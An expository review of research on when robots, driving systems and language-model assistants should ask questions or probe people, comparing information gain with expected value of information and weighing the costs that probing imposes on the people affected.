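Information gain is still common in robots that help people. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a robot that takes turns with a person to prepare a meal. The person gives a vague instruction, such as a wish for something sweet and healthy, and the robot uses a language model to list plausible recipes and assign them probabilities. It asks a question when

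entropy of the belief > C × log(number of plausible recipes).

The logarithm is the highest entropy the belief could have, so C is the fraction of maximum uncertainty that the robot tolerates. C jumps after each question and then falls steadily to a minimum, which prevents a string of interruptions. Once the robot decides to ask, it picks the question with the highest information gain. For example, asking whether the dish should be warm or chilled separates oatmeal from a parfait.

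Ghose and colleagues describe this as weighing information gain against the downside of interrupting, but their rule for when to ask uses only the current uncertainty, so the robot could interrupt even when none of its questions would reveal much. The rule also ignores whether the recipes call for different next steps. Oatmeal and parfait, for example, both need oats.

The evaluation covered 967 simulated meals with an average of 22.7 steps. Most of its measures concern how quickly and how often the robot guessed the right recipe, but it also included a count of the steps the robot wasted.

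| What the robot knew in advance | Questions per meal | Correct guesses of the recipe | Wasted steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fixed list of recipes | None allowed | 57.5% | 4.90 |
| No fixed list of recipes | 1.9 | 75.2% | 4.10 |
| All 30 recipes and ways to make them | None allowed | 68.4% | 0.12 |
| All 30 recipes and ways to make them | 1.2 | 95.0% | 0 |

Without a fixed list, about two questions saved 0.8 of a step. Asking was therefore worthwhile only if each question bothered the person less than about 0.4 of a wasted step. A larger language model reduced the number of wasted steps to 3.12, though some of that improvement probably came from the model rather than the questions.

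When the robot knew all the recipes, its questions raised the share of correct guesses by 27 percentage points but saved almost no steps. Even perfect knowledge of the recipe could have saved an average of only 0.12 steps per meal, and the robot asked about ten questions for every wasted step it avoided. This was the study's best result on the measures of inference, but a robot that used EVOI to decide when to ask would have had very little reason to ask anything.

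### Steering the cook to a revealing choice

In the same group's September 2026 study, *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, the robot steers the person, without asking questions, towards a critical decision point, a state in which people with different goals would take different next actions. A state's score is the sum, over every pair of goals, of how much the likely next actions differ.

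In one example, a person is making either a salad or a stew, which share many ingredients. The robot finishes gathering the ingredients but puts nothing in the bowl or the pan. The person has to make the next choice, and the robot can tell which dish they are making from where they put the kale.

The planner adds this score for revealing the goal to a generality score, which favors actions that fit many recipes. The researchers set the weights by experiment, at 10 for revealing the goal and 1 for generality. The first score is still an information bonus with a hand-picked weight, and the planner does not calculate how much knowing the goal would improve the meal.

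The simulated cook made each of 30 recipes in three trials, and a perfect run took 18.7 steps on average. The robot with critical decision points added 0.70 steps, compared with 7.02 for the information-gain planner based on the 2016 work by Sadigh and colleagues. A planner that worked towards likely recipes without trying to reveal the goal added 11.0. The new method identified the recipe sooner and also improved task payoff, for which extra steps are a fair measure.

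It is less clear that critical decision points caused the improvement. The information-gain planner also works towards the single most likely recipe, which is probably wrong early in a meal, so the robot wastes steps no matter how well it learns. When a researcher made a kale and tomato smoothie with the real robot, this planner fetched an onion. The new planner's preference for general actions protects it from such mistakes, but no run combined that preference with ordinary information gain.

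The researchers tested each half of their planner separately. With generality alone, the robot guessed the recipe well but wasted many steps, while with the revealing score alone, it guessed poorly but wasted fewer. The full planner did better than either half on every measure, but a designer choosing between the two halves by how well they guessed would have picked the one that wasted more steps.

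The study's other test was a game of hide-and-seek, in which the robot tried to drive a hider towards a place that would reveal the hider's route. In games with real robots, where a researcher controlled the hider, the seeking robot took 27 time steps to catch it. A robot that just moved closer whenever it saw the hider took 24 steps more. Catch time measures success at the task itself, but the comparison didn't include an information-gain planner.

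### One assistant, two criteria

The cleanest recent comparison comes from software assistants that use language models. In *Value of Information* (January 2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues compared EVOI with rules that keep asking until the assistant is confident enough. One test mixed an animal guessing game, where a right answer was worth 1, with medical diagnosis, where it was worth 10. An assistant that is 90% sure can gain at most 0.1 from further questions about the animal but up to 1 from questions about the illness, yet a single confidence threshold treats the two alike. Across all tests, EVOI matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. They did not test choosing questions by information gain.

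*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares expected value of information (EVOI) with information gain in an assistant that answers ambiguous requests. The assistant keeps a weighted list of what the user might mean, simulates the user's reply to each possible question, and estimates how good its final answer would then be. Both criteria include a penalty for messages. Another version of the assistant keeps asking questions until its entropy has fallen far enough.

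With GPT-5.4-mini as the language model, the three versions gave about equally correct answers, but the two that relied on uncertainty asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. The extra questions presumably distinguished between meanings that called for much the same answer.

Whether this matters depends on how much a question burdens the user. With a smaller model, the researchers subtracted a penalty for each clarification from a correctness score between 0 and 1. EVOI scored higher than every other method once the penalty was above 0.008. It came second when there was no penalty, as expected for a method designed to ask less. The users were simulated, so the penalties are assumptions about people's patience.

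The researchers then let the conversation continue after a wrong answer so that users could correct it. With this change, answering also revealed what the user meant, so the assistant had less to gain by asking first. The EVOI assistant took this into account, and its total number of questions and corrections fell, while the total rose for every other method, including information gain.

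## What a probe costs and whom it affects

At p = 0.5, the nudge has an EVOI of 1.5, so it is worth making only if it costs less than that. The cost includes the delay to the car and some added risk of a collision, because nudging brings the two vehicles closer together. The nudge may also make the other driver brake, which can slow the traffic behind, and it may alarm or annoy that driver, who never agreed to take part.

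Whether the nudge is worth making can depend on whose costs the designer counts. Suppose the nudge is worth 1.5 before costs, and it costs the car 0.6 and the other driver 1.2. The driver's share could come from a cost of about 2.2 each time the driver slows, which happens 55% of the time. The nudge's net value is then 0.9 if the designer counts only the car's costs, but −0.3 if the designer counts both.

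A designer who counts the other driver's losses from the nudge should also count those from the merge, which can matter more. If a wrong merge means a loss of 30 for the other driver as well as 30 for the car, the total loss is 60 and the decision threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.86. When the driver slows, p reaches only 0.82, so the car still would not merge, and the nudge has no value even if it causes no loss itself.

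### A weight for courtesy

There is a middle course between ignoring the other driver's costs and counting them in full. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, add a courtesy term to the car's own cost:

courtesy weight × max(0, driver's cost − driver's cost in a reference case).

In the example, the nudge passes if the courtesy weight is below 0.75, because 0.6 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 1.5. Because the formula takes a maximum, the car is penalized for making the driver worse off than in the reference case but not rewarded for making the driver better off.

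Sun and colleagues tried three reference cases for measuring the harm a courteous car does to a human driver: the car is not on the road, it does everything it can to help, or it carries on as it was. In a simulation, the driver wanted to turn right and the car was coming from the left. The car slowed and let the driver turn when harm was measured against either of the first two cases. It went first when harm was measured against the third, because going first then did the driver no extra harm.

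In the lane-change simulations, a car with no courtesy term cut in closely and made the driver brake. As the weight on the term rose, the car left a larger gap, and it merged behind the driver when the driver was going faster. Adding the term also improved predictions of how people drove in recorded highway traffic, which suggests that human drivers give some weight to the inconvenience they cause each other.

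### A price on risk or a limit on it

Collision risk can enter the calculation as an expected cost or as a limit. Suppose the car's cost of 0.6 consists of 0.1 for delay and 0.5 for a 1 in 2,000 chance of a crash that would cost 1,000.

If the car weighs crash risk as a penalty against the value of information, more valuable information can justify more danger. At p = 0.75, the EVOI is 5.25, so the car would accept a sharper nudge with a crash risk of 1 in 250 and a total penalty of 4.1. A hard limit of 1 in 1,000 on crash risk would rule out that nudge, however useful the answer.

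But a car that only has a limit on risk ignores any risk below it. At p = 0.95, the ordinary nudge has an EVOI of only 0.25, which is enough to justify the nudge if the car counts only the delay, but not if it also counts the risk. A designer probably needs both a limit, set by how much risk other road users can reasonably be exposed to, and a penalty for risk below that limit.

A limit also depends on how the planner estimates risk. In *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, the best settings used 100 simulated futures, and the limit applied to the average cost of the five worst. A crash with a 1 in 2,000 chance would appear in only about 5% of such batches, so a limit like this can catch such risks only if near misses also have a high cost. If the limit also depends on the planner's belief about the driver, as in the fading-bonus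 planner by Wang and colleagues, a confident but wrong belief loosens it.

The covariance-steering planner also merged with a smaller average gap to the other vehicle (7.6 metres) than the other three planners did (8.1 to 9.8 metres). The paper describes this as a deliberate choice for efficiency, but the driver behind may not agree with that choice.

### Exploring gently

In *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Hsu and Lee (2018) argue that a robot should explore gently because people may not want to be probed. They recorded ten licensed drivers in a simulator. Each drove eight times as an aggressive driver and eight times as a conservative one, while one of the researchers carefully drove the car that the robot would later control. Participants said they felt unsafe when that car changed lanes very close to them.

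The planner pays the robot an information bonus for the expected change in its belief, multiplied by a safety weight:

safety weight = (0.05 + n) / (5.05 + n),

where n is the number of times the researcher took that action in a similar situation. An action that the researcher never took earns 1% of the usual bonus. One taken five times earns half, and one taken 45 times earns 90%.

Chen and colleagues tested the planner in six scenarios, running each 200 times with simulated drivers based on the recordings. In the three where probing was safe, the robot reached its goal sooner than one that did not probe, and fewer than 2% of runs had a near miss, defined as coming within a second of a collision. In the other three, the cars started close together and the robot was moving fast. The version with the safety weight refrained from probing and learned the driver's type more slowly. The version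 without it probed and finished sooner but had many more near misses, and at the intersection its near-miss rate exceeded the 35% that an older study had suggested for ordinary traffic.

The safety weight reduces only the bonus, so the robot can still take a dangerous action if the task reward favors it. The weight also reflects what a careful person would do in the robot's position, which may not match what the person being probed would mind.

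Chen and colleagues prove that the weighted planner is still close to optimal at all but a limited number of steps, but the proof needs a bonus large enough to offset the smallest safety weight. A bonus that large would restore the full bonus to the actions the weight is meant to discourage. Their experiments instead used the bonus that worked best for the unweighted planner.

### When the car's assumptions are wrong

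The EVOI of 1.5 depends on the assumption that holding drivers slow for a nudge 20% of the time. If they actually slow 40% of the time, the car still merges ahead whenever the driver slows, and its average payoff is

0.5 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 30 = −1.5.

The nudge breaks even when holding drivers slow 30% of the time. With an accurate model, the car would calculate that slowing raises p only to 0.69, and it would merge behind. Its loss therefore comes from giving the reaction too much weight, an error that Good's theorem about free information does not rule out.

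The table shows what happens if the car keeps its original assumptions when one of them is false. All figures are for p = 0.5 and leave out the cost of the nudge. The last column gives the average fall in entropy that the car would record, using its own beliefs.

| What is actually true | Average payoff | Recorded fall in entropy (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The car's assumptions are correct | 1.5 | 0.40 |
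| Holding drivers slow 40% of the time | −1.5 | 0.38 |
| A wrong merge loses 60, not 30 | −1.5 | 0.40 |
| The nudge turns a fifth of yielding drivers into holding ones | 0 | 0.41 |
| The nudge turns a fifth of holding drivers into yielding ones | 3.0 | 0.38 |

The payoff ranges from −1.5 to 3.0, but the recorded information hardly changes, so a designer who judged the probes by information gain would see no problem in any row.

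Information gain and EVOI use the same model of how drivers react, so an error in the model affects both. Only EVOI uses the payoffs to score a probe, but the car needs them under either criterion to decide how to merge. An error in the payoffs therefore does the same damage whichever criterion chose the probe, and information gain is no safer for a designer who is unsure of them. Leaving the payoffs out of the probe's score also removes a place where someone might have questioned them.

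A designer can catch these errors by recording how merges turn out. Under the car's assumptions, 18% of drivers who slow are holding drivers. If holding drivers actually slow 40% of the time, the figure is 31%, and the difference should become obvious after a few hundred simulated merges.

### Probes that change the driver

In the fourth and fifth rows of the table, the nudge influences whether drivers yield. If it annoys a fifth of the yielding drivers into holding before they react, the share willing to yield falls to 40% and the nudge is worth 0, as it would be at p = 0.4. If it persuades a fifth of the holding drivers to yield, the share rises to 60% and the value doubles to 3.0. The car still needs to see the reaction, because 0.6 is below the decision threshold.

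A probe can also do harm by influencing the driver, even if it has no other downside. At p = 0.9, the car would merge ahead without nudging, for an average payoff of 6. If a nudge makes a fifth of the yielding drivers hold instead, only 72% of drivers still yield, and the car's best average payoff falls to 4.8, a loss of 1.2.

A probe can influence a driver by sending a signal. In the covariance-steering study, two cars arrive together at a simulated intersection where neither has right of way. The autonomous car makes small forward movements, and the other driver takes them as a commitment to cross first and yields. This avoids a deadlock, but because the movements work mainly as a claim to go first, they show little about what the driver would have done otherwise.

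*Pride and Prejudice* models lane changes with separate rewards for showing how determined the driver is to move over and for drawing an informative reaction from the other driver. When fitted to 24 recorded mandatory lane changes, the model predicted drivers' positions on held-out data with an average error of 1.46 metres, compared with 1.72 metres for a model without communication. Removing either reward raised the error to between 1.57 and 1.59 metres, so both seem to improve its predictions.

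However, the fitted weights are not evidence that people are keen to probe. The average weight on drawing a reaction was close to zero, though it varied widely between drivers, and the average weight on showing determination was negative. When the researchers replaced the reward for expected information with one based on the largest possible difference between reactions, the simulated car collided in one of the scenes. They suggest that this reward encourages more aggressive probing because it doesn't account for how unlikely extreme reactions are.

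*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) uses probing to prepare for influencing a human driver. The car first chooses the actions expected to change its belief the most, then uses what it has learned to influence the driver. In one simulation, a human driver follows the car at about 20 metres per second but would prefer 25. A car that only observes estimates the driver's preferred speed at 19.9. The probing car estimates 23.6 after 50 seconds, just above the cut-off of 23 for trying to influence the driver. It then slows to block the driver, who moves to the faster lane and ends up driving 20% faster.

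In another simulation, the lane is about to end, and the car probes to find out how large a gap the human driver needs, then opens one in the next lane. Compared with only watching, probing reduced the driver's total braking and acceleration by 14% and that of the surrounding vehicles by 38%. So probing can reduce the disruption to other people as well as add to it.

These benefits appeared in the simulation, but the probing objective did not include them. It contained a measure of information and a safety term, with a weight the researchers chose by experiment. The simulated driver also had a fixed temperament, so blocking could not make the driver angry, whereas a real driver might resent being blocked even if it was meant to help.

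Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, discusses the same problem inside the car. A partly automated vehicle approaches roadworks and asks its driver to stop watching a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and says "I'm ready." The glance may show that the driver understands the road, or only that the driver did as the car asked. Feng distinguishes behavior that an interaction reveals from behavior that it induces, and notes that a model trained on spontaneous glances may misread prompted ones. The request also takes up attention that the driver may need for taking control, so Feng argues that it is worthwhile only if it helps the driving decision enough to justify the attention and time it takes.

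### Drivers who respond strategically

The example has so far assumed that a driver's reaction depends only on temperament and the nudge, but drivers may also learn how the car responds to their reaction. If the car merges behind whenever a driver fails to slow, a driver who would rather stay in front can do so by not slowing. With the payoffs in the example, the nudge at p = 0.5 has no value once fewer than 60% of yielding drivers slow for it.

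*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes an online game in which people learned to take advantage of an autonomous car that yielded to them. A participant and the car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends 20 times, and the participant earned more for crossing sooner. One version of the car always backed off if the participant drove onto the bridge, even when the car had right of way. Eighteen people met this version, one of whom wrote that "the other car was completely submissive." Sixteen of the 18 took advantage of it at least once, and most kept doing so.

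Another version of the car retaliated in the next round by blocking the bridge long enough to cut the participant's earnings to two cents at most. Most participants who met it stopped bullying after a few rounds. The retaliating car also sounded its horn, which may explain part of the effect. Retaliation would be hard to use in a merge, because the car seldom meets the same driver again and blocking one driver delays everyone behind.

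There is some evidence of similar behavior on real roads. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cases of drivers cutting in front of Waymo cars with 3,172 cases of drivers cutting in front of human-driven cars. The median gap was 7.6 metres in front of Waymo cars and 9.6 metres in front of human-driven cars. The difference was about as large in cases at similar speeds.

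According to Alhuraish and colleagues, drivers may be exploiting a car that they expect to give way, or they may have correctly learned that it brakes reliably. The drivers who cut in front of Waymo cars were also pulling away from them faster, which makes a short gap less dangerous, and they left gaps under 5 metres less often (9% of cases against 14%). *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) cites earlier findings of abrupt merges in front of autonomous cars, and a dissenting view that drivers' reactions depend on how much they trust the technology, not on how the car drives.

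Information can have a negative value once other people adapt to what the car can observe. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with two companies that make the same product. Suppose the price is 12 minus their total output and production is free. If they choose their output at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one chooses first and the other can see the choice, the first makes 6 units and the second does best by making 3, so being able to see the choice reduces the second company's earnings from 16 to 9.

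The merge can work the same way. Suppose 90% of drivers are willing to make room, but only if they think the car will merge regardless. If drivers expect the car to merge without watching them, the willing ones make room and the car's average payoff is 6. If they know it watches and backs off when the gap closes, they close the gap, and the car merges behind them for a payoff of 0. Being able to see their reaction therefore lowers the car's average payoff by 6. The car can't credibly threaten to ignore what it sees, because merging into a closed gap has a payoff of −30.

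Merging without looking wouldn't solve the problem, since one driver in ten would still hold. But the example shows that a designer can't value a probe by its effect on one merge if drivers will learn from the probe. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) describes a game in which one player's knowledge of the other's move hurts both, because the other player switches to a safer option. The informed player would do better by committing to ignore the information, if that were possible.

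### How real drivers react to being probed

Few studies have examined this. Sadigh and colleagues (2016) did not, and most later planners have been tested only with simulated drivers. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) reviewed the research in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*. They found that studies of how drivers interact with autonomous cars are scarce, and that most use cars with pre-programmed movements that don't respond to the driver. One of the most thorough evaluations they found had 24 participants, each of whom encountered the controller only three times.

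Scarì and colleagues had people in a driving simulator merge with a car that used a controller from Sadigh and colleagues. They measured how safe participants felt, how they rated the other car's behavior, how hard they had to work and whether the merge succeeded, and compared the results with merges between two human drivers. They report important differences in the drivers' experience. The study compared a whole controller with a human driver, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from probing.

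Some drivers may not notice a probe. In a simulator study of overtaking, *In the driver's mind* (2024), small changes in the motion of an oncoming autonomous car made no observable difference to whether people overtook. People may be insensitive to such changes, or the simulator's display may have been too coarse to show them. A probe that drivers don't notice reveals nothing about their intent and still delays the car.

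*Pride and Prejudice* also reports a study in which ten people drove in pairs in linked simulators and were asked about trust and road rage after each merge. Road rage ratings were higher when intent was expressed less clearly. But people drove both cars, so the study doesn't show how they would feel about a probing robot.

None of these studies provides a figure for the driver's share of the cost, such as the 1.2 in the example. Feng proposes a way to collect better evidence about messages to a car's own driver, and the same method would work for nudges. Researchers would randomly vary the car's actions in a simulator and record what it did each time, including when it did nothing. Without randomization, probing may look harmless only because the car probed in easy situations. Comparing drivers' braking and discomfort with and without a nudge would help to estimate their share of the cost,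 and the same data would show how often each kind of driver slows.
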